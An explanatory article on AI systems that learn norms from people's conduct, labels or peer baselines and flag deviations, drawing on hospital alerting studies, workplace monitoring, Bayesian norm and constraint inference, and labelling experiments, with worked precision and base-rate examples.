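# AI systems that learn norms from people and flag people's deviations

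## What these systems do and where their norms come from

Some AI systems learn from people's conduct or judgments what is normal or acceptable in a given situation, then alert someone when a person departs from it. Hospitals can use them to flag unusual prescriptions, transport companies to monitor drivers, and employers to compare a worker with colleagues. These systems apply learned norms, which the software infers from examples, rather than written rules, which a regulator, employer or profession sets out in advance.

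In one case from a teaching hospital in the Pittsburgh area, a heart-surgery patient had been taking levothyroxine, a replacement for thyroid hormone, since before the operation. The staff ordered a week's supply, but the patient stayed longer and nobody renewed the order. Software trained on the records of nearly 2,900 earlier heart-surgery patients estimated a high probability that doctors would continue the drug, so it generated an alert recommending a new order. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2013), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, ran the software on archived records, so the alert went to a panel of reviewing physicians rather than to the doctor on the ward. The reviewers judged it correct.

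The same software also produced an alert about heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Patients normally receive it after heart surgery, but this patient was not getting it two days after an operation. The patient was bleeding, and the surgeons were operating again to stop it. Only the free-text progress notes recorded this, and the software did not process them. The reviewers judged the alert wrong. The same calculation produced both alerts because both omissions were statistically rare, but only the first omission was a mistake.

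### The cycle

At eight every morning, the Pittsburgh software took a snapshot of each patient's record, covering the laboratory results, drugs and procedures so far, and linked it to whatever the staff ordered over the next 24 hours. From these snapshots it inferred several hundred norms, one for each drug and laboratory test. Each norm was a model of how likely doctors were to order that drug or test for a patient in that state.

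The software then compared what the staff had done with the model's estimate and gave less probable actions higher scores. A deviation is an action that scores as too unlikely under the norm, or as a violation of it. An alert (or flag) is the message that reports a deviation. The software issued one only if the action looked improbable given the patient's state beforehand and still improbable given the state a day later.

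The last step is retraining on newer records. Visweswaran, Mezger and colleagues, in *Identifying Deviations from Usual Medical Care using a Statistical Approach*, count periodic automatic retraining among the advantages of learning from past care. Retraining lets the norm keep up with practice, but the newer records also reflect the system's own effects. If doctors comply with the alerts, the next batch of records will contain fewer departures, and the next model will score the remaining ones as rarer. This feedback loop might produce ossification, the freezing of a norm because alerts discourage departures before anyone can find out whether they were better.

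### Four sources of a norm

The Pittsburgh systems drew their norms from a statistical model of past conduct. Visweswaran and colleagues used five facts about a patient on admission to intensive care (diagnosis, age, sex, the particular unit and a severity score) to estimate the chance that the patient would receive a given drug within a day. If the estimate was at least 80% and the patient did not get the drug, they counted a deviation, unless the staff had given a close equivalent, such as hydrocodone in place of oxycodone. The model learned its estimates from past records, but the researchers added the exception for equivalents from their medical knowledge. The approach depends on their stated assumption that past records reflect the local standard of care.

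A developer can instead have people label descriptions, pictures or records of what someone did as violations or not, then train a model on those labels to predict the label for a new case. The Pittsburgh reviewers' verdicts could serve as such labels, though Hauskrecht and colleagues used them only to grade the alerts.

An AI system can learn things about norms from people's judgments that it can't learn from their conduct. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, point out that when people obey a prohibition, there is usually nothing to observe. Conduct alone also doesn't show whether people are following a norm or doing what they want. On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many queue for it, but only the queueing follows a norm, which becomes clear when someone is scolded for pushing in. Similarly, in *NormGym*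 (2026), a test in which an AI agent must work out a community's arbitrary norms, compliant behaviour narrows down the candidate norms, while public sanctions are direct evidence of what the community forbids.

Another source of norms is a baseline drawn from a person's peers or from their own past. According to cloudscout.one's *Microsoft Purview compliance portal*, a repost of a Microsoft notice, the company's workplace-monitoring product totals the data a user has sent out of the organisation over the past 30 days and assigns a risk score if the total is unusual for the organisation or for the user's peer group. The product forms peer groups, according to the notice, from people who, for example, use the same shared file sites or belong to the same team. With a personal baseline, an employee who has always downloaded 500 files a day would not be flagged, but a colleague who jumped from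 five to 50 would be. A total reveals little about why someone acted, which is a drawback compared with the hospital models and their detailed picture of the patient. Comparing people only with their teammates would also miss a bad habit that the whole team shares.

The newest source of norms is the large language model, which has learned roughly what people approve and disapprove of from an enormous body of human text. A developer can prompt it with guidelines and a record of what somebody did, and have it list the violations. *Cultural Compass* (2026) describes a system of this kind, in which one prompt has the model identify the cultural norms relevant to a conversation and another has it look for breaches. That system checks chatbots' replies rather than people's conduct, but a clinic could check a doctor's notes the same way, with national treatment guidelines in the prompt. The model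 would then use what it had learned to settle whatever the written guidelines leave open, such as which passage applies and whether an odd case is a breach.

It is doubtful that language models handle that learned part well. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) put a newcomer model into a debate with two other models that shared a hidden and deliberately silly norm, such as replacing "because" with a made-up word. The others refused to share their reasoning whenever the newcomer broke the norm. A newcomer with only a memory of earlier debates largely failed to learn the norm. Adding components for inferring norms helped, though unevenly.

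When the group also had meaningless habits, the newcomer copied these along with the enforced norm, and kept copying them even when the researchers penalised it for doing so. In one run the only real norm was to include a certain symbol, but the newcomer's norm component produced a description that also required a second symbol and two words, all of which were just habits. These were AI agents with toy conventions, so the finding applies to monitoring people only by analogy. Still, a monitor that treats a habit as an obligation will send alerts about people who have done nothing wrong. Wynn and colleagues add that norms change too fast, and differ too much between groups, for a model's stored knowledge to keep up with them.

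A nurse who thinks a written rule is mistaken can read it, quote it and argue against it, but a learned norm usually has no text to quote. However, Hauskrecht and colleagues note that experts spend a long time writing rules, that the rules cover only a small part of what can go wrong, and that hospitals quite often switch alert rules off because of false alarms. Visweswaran and colleagues suggest using rules where good practice is settled, important and easy to codify, and statistical methods for the rest.

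Many products are roughly this kind of hybrid. In Microsoft's, employers build their monitoring policies from templates, with names like "Data theft by departing users", and can adjust the thresholds of built-in indicators. All of this is written in advance, but the comparison with peers is learned.

### What people do and what they approve of

Social psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which are what most people in a group do, from injunctive norms, which are what people in the group think one ought to do. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) gives the example of an online meeting where everyone has their camera on. The descriptive norm is to keep it on, while the injunctive norm depends on how the others would judge someone who switched it off.

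Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, warned that what people do is easy to confuse with what they approve of, because people mostly do what they approve of. To separate the two, they tucked handbills under drivers' windscreen wipers in a hospital car park. When the floor was clean, 11% of drivers dropped the handbill. When the researchers had covered the floor with rubbish, 41% did, although general disapproval of littering had presumably not changed. The figure rose to 54% among drivers who had also just seen someone else drop a handbill onto the dirty floor. A monitor trained on that last group would have learned that people usually litter, and would have scored those who didn't as slightly unusual.

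A system that learns from conduct alone learns a descriptive norm, so its alerts indicate what people ought to do only if most people in the data acted well. In medicine that is often a reasonable assumption. But rare conduct can be right, as with the heparin, and Visweswaran and colleagues acknowledge that unusual care may be intended and justified. Common conduct can also be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) observes that many social norms are harmful or inefficient, such as those that discriminate against women and minorities.

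The best-known account of a bad habit that became normal is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets, and engineers had found damage to them after earlier flights. *The Normalization of Deviance*, from the University of Chicago Press, quotes Vaughan as saying that each time, the departure from predicted performance "was redefined as an acceptable risk". The shuttle kept coming back, and NASA judged new damage by what it had accepted before. Hours before the final launch, engineers advised against flying below 53°F, but managers overruled them and the shuttle lifted off at 36°F.

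Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she had expected a story of misconduct but found in the archives that NASA had a clear decision procedure and had followed it consistently. Had a model been retrained every year on those launch decisions, it would have drifted along with them and might well have flagged a refusal to fly as a deviation.

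Banja (2010), in *The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery*, describes neonatal nurses who had to have a colleague witness the disposal of leftover drugs and confirm it with her own password. They were busy and rather insulted by the rule, so they swapped passwords and each entered both. A model trained on the drug cabinet's log would have detected no violations. *Why digital health fails silently* argues more generally that workarounds to health software become routine and hide the weakness they get around.

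People's judgments are not always a safer source of norms than their conduct. In *A qualitative study of speaking out about patient safety concerns*, a junior doctor in intensive care describes inserting central lines (catheters that run into a large vein) with only gloves for protection, because the consultant allowed no other way. The consultant's sanctions enforced a bad norm, and a system trained on that consultant's labels would have learned it. People also misjudge what others approve of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a survey in which every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords estimated that only half of other landlords would be.

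### Thresholds, errors and who gets the alert

Somebody has to choose the threshold, the score beyond which a deviation triggers an alert. In *Data-driven identification of unusual clinical actions in the ICU*, Hauskrecht, Visweswaran and colleagues based it on how often doctors order each item, and their setting limited the software to at most about one alert for every 20 orders. Microsoft tells customers who get too many alerts about an activity that they can change its thresholds or remove it from the policy.

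Precision is the share of alerts that point to a real problem, and recall is the share of real problems that trigger an alert. Suppose the staff of a ward make ten real prescribing errors in a month, and the software sends 20 alerts, eight of which each point to a different error. Precision is then 8 out of 20, or 40%, and recall is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Lowering the threshold for sending an alert will usually catch more errors but also produce more false alarms.

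Recall is much harder to measure than precision, because someone has to search for errors in the cases that triggered no alert. In the intensive-care study, reviewers judged 52% of the alerts to be true. This figure measures precision but doesn't show how many errors the software missed.

A person overrides an alert by dismissing it and carrying on. The surgeons with the bleeding patient would have been right to override the heparin alert if it had reached them. But people also dismiss useful alerts, especially once alerts have become numerous, repetitive or often wrong. This decline in response is called alert fatigue. Because of it, a high override rate is weak evidence about how many alerts were mistaken.

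Most of these systems work in one of three settings. In clinics, software monitors the orders and notes of doctors and nurses, and the alert usually goes to the clinician treating the patient, who changes the order or overrides the alert. In vehicles, a camera tracks the driver's eyes, head or hands, and the alert sounds in the cab, though in a commercial fleet it may also reach a manager who can coach or discipline the driver. In workplaces, software monitors what employees do with files, messages and devices, and the alert goes to a reviewer, who in Microsoft's product can dismiss it, send the employee a reminder, or open a case that may end up with legal investigators. Drivers who resent a safety warning can at least complain of paternalism, which is interference with people's choices against their will and for their own good, but employees may never learn of an alert that a reviewer dismisses.

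## The mathematics of inferring a norm and flagging a deviation

The Pittsburgh software flagged an order, or a missing order, that looked improbable given the records of earlier patients. That calculation takes a few lines, but inferring an explicit rule, such as "never do this", takes more mathematics and stronger assumptions. With either approach, conduct alone often doesn't reveal why people acted as they did, and when mistakes are rare, most alerts from even a good detector can be false.

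### Scoring an unlikely action

*Conditional Outlier Detection for Clinical Alerting* (Hauskrecht, Valko and colleagues, 2010) describes a heart-surgery patient who has been on heparin for six days and whose platelet count is low and still falling. This may be a life-threatening reaction to the drug. Doctors would typically order a laboratory test to confirm the reaction unless something else, such as bleeding, explains the fall, so failing to order the test is a deviation.

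Write s for the patient's situation and a for what the staff did. P(a|s), the probability of a given s, is how often staff did a in past cases like s. The score is then

score = 1 − P(a|s)

and the software sends an alert when the score passes a threshold.

Suppose the records contain 400 earlier patients in situation s, and doctors ordered the test for 380 of them. Then P(test|s) is 0.95 and P(no test|s) is 0.05. If today's patient has had no test, the omission scores 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. A threshold of 0.90 flags anything with a probability below 10%, so the omission counts as a deviation. Without conditioning on s, the omission would look normal. If only 2% of all patients in the hospital ever have this test, "no test" has a probability of 98%.

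The software then rescored the action against the patient's state a day later and kept the lower score. Suppose the first score is 0.95. If the platelets have recovered by the next morning, and 40% of patients in the new state go without the test, the second score is 0.60, so the software keeps 0.60 and sends no alert. If the platelets have kept falling and the second score is 0.96, it keeps 0.95 and sends the alert.

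In practice, nobody finds 400 matching patients. The researchers described each patient with 9,282 features, such as the latest value of a blood test and its slope since the previous one, so hardly any two patients were alike. Instead, the model for each drug or test (a support vector machine) finds the boundary that best separates the patients who got it from those who didn't. A formula then converts a patient's position relative to the boundary into a probability. These probabilities are the learned norm. People chose everything else, including the features, the double check and the threshold.

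Even when the model is good, the score doesn't reflect how much evidence lies behind it. If doctors had ordered the test for 19 patients out of 20, the score would still be 0.95, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to almost 100%. With 380 out of 400, the range would be roughly 92% to 97%. Hauskrecht and colleagues dealt with the worst cases by leaving out any item that fewer than 20 patients had received.

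A low probability can also just mean that there are many good options. If doctors choose evenly among 20 equally good antibiotics, each has a probability of 5%, and every choice scores 0.95, the same as the missing platelet test. One remedy is to compare the action's probability in this situation with its probability in general. Onnes, Dastani and Renooij (2023), in *Bayesian Network Conflict Detection for Normative Monitoring of Black-Box Systems*, use a score of this type, which works out as

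conflict = log [ P(a) / P(a|s) ]

The result is positive when the situation makes the action less likely than usual. An antibiotic that 1% of all patients receive, and 5% of patients like this one, gets a negative score and is not flagged. Omitting the test, which happens with 98% of all patients but only 5% of patients like this one, gets a clearly positive score. Onnes and colleagues designed the measure to check the outputs of AI systems rather than people, and they propose building the norm from experts' knowledge, so it would be closer to a written rule than a learned one. They also point out that a positive value means only that the probability has dropped, which may not be reason enough to flag the action.

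### Inferring a rule from conduct and rebukes

To give a learned norm a readable text, some researchers write down many candidate rules and use people's conduct to work out which of them are in force. In *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016) did this for simulated agents moving around a map of 35 points. The candidates were rules such as "never visit this point" or "after this point, go straight to that one". For each candidate, they tracked the odds that the rule exists, compared with there being no norms at all, and updated them after every observation:

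new odds = old odds × P(observation | rule) / P(observation | no norms)

Suppose that two equally short corridors, B and C, lead from a ward to the pharmacy, and the candidate rule is "don't use B". The odds in favour of the rule start at 0.5, the value Cranefield and colleagues used. Assume that 70% of staff would obey such a rule and the rest would pick a corridor at random. Without the rule, half of all staff take C. With it, 85% do (the 70% who obey, plus half of the other 30%). Each person who takes C therefore multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.5, or 1.7, and five in a row raise them to about 7 to 1.

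A sixth person then takes B. The chance of this is 15% with the rule and 50% without it, so the odds in favour of the rule fall to about 2 to 1. Other people's reaction changes the odds far more. Cranefield and colleagues assumed that others notice 99% of violations and punish 99% of those they notice, and that there is a 1% chance of somebody being rebuked for no normative reason. On these figures, a rebuke is about 98 times as likely if the person has just broken a rule, so it raises the odds to roughly 209 to 1. If nobody reacts, the odds fall to about 1 to 24.

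People's judgments move in the same directions. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, gave 200 Americans two short stories, one about a diner who leaves a tray on the table. Participants thought a norm of returning trays was less likely after the diner walked off, and more likely again if an onlooker then asked the diner to return the tray.

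The corridor figures depend heavily on how often people rebuke violations. If only one violation in ten draws a visible rebuke, which seems more realistic for a ward, silence multiplies the odds by 0.9 instead of 0.02 and is almost no evidence against the rule. Another difficulty, which Wynn and colleagues note, is that a sanction often carries no explicit information about which rule someone broke. A rebuke in corridor B therefore raises the odds of every candidate rule that the person was breaking at that moment, including, say, one against carrying coffee.

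In simulations by Cranefield and colleagues, the method needed few observations but made many mistakes. After watching 20 journeys by agents that almost always complied, an agent that planned journeys using the inferred rules still broke the real ones about 35% of the time. An older method, which inferred rules from the states that agents avoided or always reached, did much worse. After five observations, its rules prohibited every journey that the real rules allowed.

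In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) tried a similar approach in a richer simulated world, where agents harvest apples, clean a river and pay each other for the work. A newcomer watched three experienced agents and updated its belief in each of 68 possible norms. It assumed that everyone was pursuing their own rewards within a shared set of norms, so it treated an agent passing up an easy apple as evidence of a prohibition. Five of the 68 norms were in force, and the newcomer learned most of them within 300 steps, whereas methods without such explicit rules need millions.

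But the newcomer also learned many norms that didn't exist. By the end it had found 83% of the real norms, though only 32% of the norms it had accepted were real. More evidence made this worse, as that share had been 47% a quarter of the way through. Some of the false norms were near-duplicates of true ones. Others were what Oldenburg and Tan call "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". For example, agents never moved around while the river was more than 55% dirty, only because somebody always cleaned it before it got that dirty, and the newcomer concluded that moving at such times was forbidden.

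It also made the opposite mistake. Farmers had a duty to pay the cleaner, but they often failed because they had to chase the cleaner around the map. The newcomer's confidence in this duty ended at only 0.4, because it counted frequent failure as evidence that there was no duty. A monitor with the same flaw would drop the norms that people find hardest to keep, such as washing hands between patients on an understaffed ward.

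Both methods need someone to supply the possible rules in advance. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021) loosens this requirement by searching through rules generated by a grammar, much as a grammar of English generates sentences.

Large language models can propose rules in plain words without any such grammar, but they use the evidence poorly. In *NormGym*, the best model tested, Claude Opus 5, finished its task without breaking the hidden norm in 55% of trials. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44% of trials, and in 91% when told the norm, so most of its difficulty was in inferring the norm. The models learned mainly from being punished themselves, less from seeing others punished, and hardly at all from seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol kept a false rule while other agents made 173 unpunished moves that contradicted it. Learning poorly from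 others' conduct is a bad sign for monitoring, because a monitor commits no violations of its own and has only that conduct to learn from.

### Inferring a prohibition from what people avoid

Most records contain few rebukes, so constraint inference instead looks for options that should attract people but that they keep passing up. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first model what people would do if nothing were forbidden. In this model, the probability of a path is proportional to e^R, where R is the path's reward (for someone walking, a shorter distance means a higher reward). People take better paths more often, but they don't always take the best one. Forbidding something removes some paths and makes each remaining path more probable. The prohibition that best explains people's behavior is the one that removes the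 most probability without removing any path that someone took.

Suppose there are three routes from the ward to the pharmacy. The model predicts that 60% of people will cut through a storeroom, 37% will take the main corridor and 3% will walk around the outside. Ten people go, and all ten take the corridor. If nothing is forbidden, the chance of that is about 1 in 21,000. If the storeroom is off limits, the corridor's share rises to 37 out of 40, and the chance that all ten take it rises to 46%. So a ban on the storeroom explains their behavior very well.

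However, forbidding the outside route too would raise the chance to 100%. The theory that both routes are forbidden therefore fits best, even though hardly anyone would have gone outside anyway. Scobee and Sastry point out that if any combination of prohibitions is possible, the best-fitting theory always forbids everything that nobody did. They therefore add one prohibition at a time and stop when the next one improves the fit too little. They measure fit with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a gap between predicted and observed conduct. The storeroom ban improves the fit by 0.92 and the outside ban by a further 0.08, so their threshold of 0.1 would keep the first ban and reject the second. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a version with an explicit penalty for the number of things forbidden.

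Scobee and Sastry tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They had learned the walkers' preferences beforehand from people crossing the empty space. The method correctly inferred that something was in the middle, but it also ruled out three squares of floor that people were free to cross. The test was small, and the method found an object rather than a norm.

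The method also requires that nobody in the data ever breaks the rule. If one porter cuts through the storeroom, the method rules out a ban on entering it, no matter how many colleagues avoid it. Real workplace records usually contain many violations, so the Bayesian approach, which allows for some, seems better suited to monitoring people.

Papers from 2025 and 2026 have clarified what constraint inference recovers and relaxed some of its assumptions. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) consider an expert driver who never hits a tree. This driver must also avoid every combination of position and speed that makes hitting a tree unavoidable. "Don't hit a tree" and "don't get into a position where you can't help hitting a tree" therefore lead to exactly the same driving, and they prove that safe driving alone can't distinguish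 the two rules. The method recovers the wider prohibition, whose extent depends on the vehicle. Software that learned a norm for following distance from heavy lorries would flag car drivers at distances that are safe for a car.

*ILCL* (2025) extends the approach to the order of events, whereas the usual methods evaluate each state and action separately. This matters for professional norms because checking for allergies and prescribing penicillin are each acceptable, but the check must come first.

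*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) addresses the shortage of examples of violations by learning constraints from safe demonstrations alone. Earlier methods needed either an exact model of how actions change the world or data that might include violations. The new method learns from the demonstrations roughly what each action leads to, then generates similar courses of action that would have earned the expert a higher reward. Because the expert passed these up, the method treats them as likely violations. On simulated robots, it learned safer constraints than existing methods that work from fixed data. It still relies on knowing what the expert was trying to achieve, which is harder to determine for a surgeon than for a robot.

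In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask whether a separate prohibition is necessary or whether it could be built into the reward as a large penalty. Building it into the reward simplifies the calculation, but the result carries over less well to new environments.

### What conduct leaves open

All ten people may have avoided the storeroom because the hospital forbids going through it, because it is full of boxes and slow to get through, or because they are new and don't know that it has a second door. The records are identical in each case, so more records of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation is right.

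The inference of a ban depended on assuming that 60% of people would otherwise have used the storeroom. If the boxes reduce that figure to 5%, people's avoidance of the room is almost no evidence of a ban. The corridor example has the same weakness. If C is the pleasanter corridor and 90% of staff would take it anyway, seeing five people in C leaves the odds of a rule at about 0.7 to 1, instead of 7 to 1. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that many different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same conduct, so constraint inference methods usually assume that the rewards are known. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) says this assumption is often unrealistic and presents a method that works without it.

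An option can also be missing from the data because it is impossible. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because of its engine. Their method counts both as constraints. This causes no false alarms while every monitored car has the same engine limit, but a monitor using these constraints would flag the driver of a more powerful car for accelerating faster than 4 m/s², even though no norm forbids it.

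Some designers assume that any unseen behaviour is unsafe. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) describes a rival method that works this way. The assumption is a reasonable precaution for a robot that can do its job by copying what it has seen, but a monitor built on it would flag anyone who did something new.

A change in circumstances can show which explanation is right when more of the same data can't. If people start using the storeroom after someone clears out the boxes, they had been avoiding it because of the effort. If they start once they hear about the second door, the reason was ignorance. Rebukes are the best evidence of a ban. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) defines normative behaviour by such reactions, counting an action as normative when people conventionally encourage it or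 discourage the alternative.

Rare actions are just as ambiguous. P(a|s) is the same whether the action is a slip, a justified exception or an improvement, because the formula doesn't include the reasons for an action or its results.

Exceptions are the easiest of these to handle in principle. If s includes the reason for the exception, the action is no longer improbable. If the software had processed the notes on the bleeding patient, withholding heparin would probably have looked normal. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) does something similar for explicit rules, using an algorithm that learns from data which reasons make a norm inapplicable in a given context and which make it apply again. Both approaches work only if the reason was recorded.

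Improvements are harder to recognise, because someone has to compare outcomes, and a rare practice provides few outcomes to compare. Suppose that 4,000 patients had the same operation. Most received the standard dose of a drug, and 10% of them had complications. A few doctors gave the other 20 patients a different dose, which actually halves the risk. We would expect one complication among those 20 instead of two, but even if the new dose were no better, there would be a 39% chance of seeing at most one. The new dose has a probability of 0.5% and scores 0.995, so the software flags it every time, and practice could ossify long before enough patients had received the dose to judge it.

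### Base rates and thresholds

Suppose a detector has none of these problems but still makes some mistakes. A hospital issues 10,000 orders, and 100 of them (1%) are wrong. The detector has a recall of 90%, so it catches 90 of the wrong orders. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 correct orders, which is 495. Of its 585 alerts, 90 are right, so its precision is about 15%.

This surprises people, because a detector that is right about 90% of bad orders and 95% of good ones sounds accurate. The trouble is that there are 99 times as many good orders as bad ones, so a small error rate on the good ones produces more alerts than a high success rate on the bad. In general, if b is the share of orders that are wrong (the base rate), r is the recall and f is the share of sound orders that the detector wrongly flags, then

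precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Precision therefore depends on the ward's error rate as well as the software, so the same detector would give less useful alerts to more careful staff. Its precision would be 67% on a ward where 10% of orders are wrong, but under 2% on a ward where only one order in 1,000 is wrong.

Reducing false flags raises precision far more than catching the last few errors does. If f falls from 5% to 0.5%, false alerts drop from 495 to about 50, and precision rises from 15% to about 65%. Raising recall from 90% to 100% while leaving f at 5% would lift precision only to 17%.

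But if a hospital gets that tenfold reduction by making the threshold stricter, it will usually miss more real errors too, because some of them look only mildly unusual. To keep recall at 90%, the hospital would need a better detector, perhaps one with access to the progress notes. The table compares three thresholds on one detector with a better detector, again for 10,000 orders with 100 errors. The figures for the medium and strict thresholds are invented.

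| Setting | Recall | Sound orders flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose threshold | 90% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Medium threshold | 70% | 1% | 70 | 99 | 41% |
| Strict threshold | 50% | 0.5% | 50 | about 50 | 50% |
| Better detector | 90% | 0.5% | 90 | about 50 | 65% |

The best threshold depends on how bad a missed error is compared with a needless interruption. If catching one error is worth 20 needless interruptions, an alert is worth sending whenever the chance that it is right exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%, so even the loose threshold may be defensible. But applying this rule requires the probability that an action is wrong, and the outlier score only measures how unusual the action is. A score of 0.95 doesn't mean a 95% chance of an error. Still, the score and the chance of an error tend to rise together. When Hauskrecht and colleagues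 had physicians review a selection of alerts, the physicians judged 19% of the lowest-scoring alerts useful, compared with 72% of the highest-scoring ones.

False alerts also increase with the number of norms a system checks. The Pittsburgh researchers considered 335 laboratory tests and 407 drugs, which makes 742 decisions per patient per day. If a model for each decision wrongly flagged 0.5% of sound decisions, the system would raise nearly four false alerts per patient per day. The researchers discarded many of their models because they predicted too poorly.

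The cost calculation also assumes that people keep reading the alerts. Suppose that doctors act on only a fifth of the true alerts when the loose threshold produces 585 alerts, but on four-fifths when the strict threshold produces about 100. Doctors then correct 18 errors with the loose threshold and 40 with the strict one, although the loose threshold detects almost twice as many.

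## Experiments on how people's judgments become training labels

Developers can calculate precision and recall only if someone has decided which actions were wrong. When a system learns its norm from people's labels, those decisions are also its training data. Developers often collect labels from crowd workers, who are paid a small amount to answer short questions online about pictures or texts. The wording of the questions affects how harsh the finished system is.

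Suppose a school wants software that flags breaches of its dress code. The developer could show labellers photographs and ask whether each outfit breaks the code. Or the labellers could report only whether an outfit includes, say, a short skirt, and the software would apply the rule afterwards. The second method looks more objective, and it is often cheaper because the developer can reuse existing labels. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that the factual questions lead to more violations being flagged, although logically both methods should flag the same outfits.

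### The facts-versus-norms experiment

The researchers invented four codes, each banning three features. A dress code banned high skin exposure, short shorts or skirts, and clothes with text or images on them. A school meal policy banned meals with a lot of sugar, a lot of fried food, or less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables. An apartment building's pet policy banned dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. A discussion forum's rules banned threats, obscene language, and negative remarks about race, religion and similar characteristics.

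For each code, the researchers gathered 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 people labelled each item in each condition. In the factual condition, labellers said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the code. If a labeller reported any feature, the researchers counted a violation. In the normative condition, labellers read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their answer. Nobody worked in both conditions for the same code. In all, 3,373 people took part.

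The share of labellers whose answers amounted to a violation differed between the conditions by an average of about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments and about 20 points for meals and pets, ignoring the direction of the difference. The share was usually higher with the factual questions. When direction is counted, it was higher by up to 8 points for clothing and comments and by 15 to 20 points for meals and pets.

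Each condition had only 20 people, so the gap on a single item had to be large to be statistically significant. The gap was significant for 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. Up to 5% of items would show a significant gap by chance even if the instructions made no difference, so the result for individual comments is weak. The average gap was still significant for all four codes. Among meals whose features people disagreed about, up to 63% got significantly different verdicts.

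The researchers also tested whether people who read the code might have answered differently because they knew the setting. Bare shoulders, for example, may look like high exposure at the office but not on a night out. A third group answered the factual questions knowing the setting, such as an office or school, but not the rule. Their answers also differed significantly from those of the people judging violations. For meals and pets, knowing the setting made no significant difference. In smaller checks, it also didn't matter whether people were asked about violating the code or complying with it, or whether they gave their verdict before or after reporting the features.

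### Why detecting facts and applying a rule can be harsher

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge violations. A mistaken verdict may harm someone, whereas a mistake about a fact only misdescribes the world. Suppose a rule bans large dogs, and a labeller is 60% sure that a dog counts as large. She says yes when asked whether it is large. But if she thinks turning away an acceptable dog is twice as bad as admitting an unacceptable one, she needs to be two-thirds sure before she reports a violation, so she says the dog doesn't break the rule.

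When software applies the rule afterwards, it leaves out this caution, and the difference grows because any one feature is enough to break the rule. Suppose 20% of labellers report each of the three features in a borderline meal when asked about facts, but only 12% do when judging the rule. If the three answers are independent, 49% of the first group and 32% of the second will report at least one feature, so an 8-point gap on each feature becomes a 17-point gap in the verdicts. In the experiment, people reported 11 of the 12 features less often when judging the rule.

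The researchers interpret the leniency as labellers giving people the benefit of the doubt, but they didn't test this directly. They also don't assume that the factual method is the correct one, since juries usually give a verdict without first reporting what they found on each fact. Still, a hospital might reasonably prefer the harsher labels, because the patient bears the risk when a labeller gives a doctor the benefit of the doubt about a dangerous dose.

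The researchers then trained image and text models on each set of labels and tested them against people's verdicts on new items. The codes were written rules, and the models learned how to apply vague words in them, such as "large" and "aggressive". For all four codes, the models trained on factual labels were less accurate than those trained on people's verdicts and wrongly flagged more items. The loss of accuracy was as large as that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For the comments, switching to a larger model raised accuracy by about 2%, while training the small model on people's verdicts raised it by 5.5%, though results for comments varied a lot between training runs.

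These gaps probably wouldn't be the same size in a real workplace. The researchers chose items in which at least one banned feature was arguably present, so their collections contained more borderline cases than an ordinary school canteen would. The labellers were crowd workers in the United States and Canada who would never meet the dog's owner. The gap could widen if labellers knew the person they were judging, or reverse if they expected blame for every violation they missed. The models were also small by current standards and encoded far less general information about how people apply rules than a modern language model does.

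### Tests with current language models

*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest parallel with current models. Six language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, judged whether chatbots had broken any of 57 written rules in 500 conversations with users. Each model judged the rules both one at a time and all together, giving a verdict on each. For 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the model, the verdicts differed significantly between the two methods, and the model was almost always more lenient when given the whole list. In one conversation, a chatbot had told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke the rule against giving regulated advice when given that rule alone, but not when given all 57.

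Splitting a judgment into parts makes these models harsher too, although Liao and colleagues asked only about violations, while one of Balagopalan and colleagues' questions was about facts. The harsher verdict isn't necessarily right. If a model wrongly finds a breach of each rule 2% of the time, and the errors are independent, checking 57 rules separately will wrongly flag 68% of faultless conversations. But a model given a long list of rules may give too little weight to one meant to be absolute. Requiring the models to go through the list rule by rule made three of them more consistent and two less consistent.

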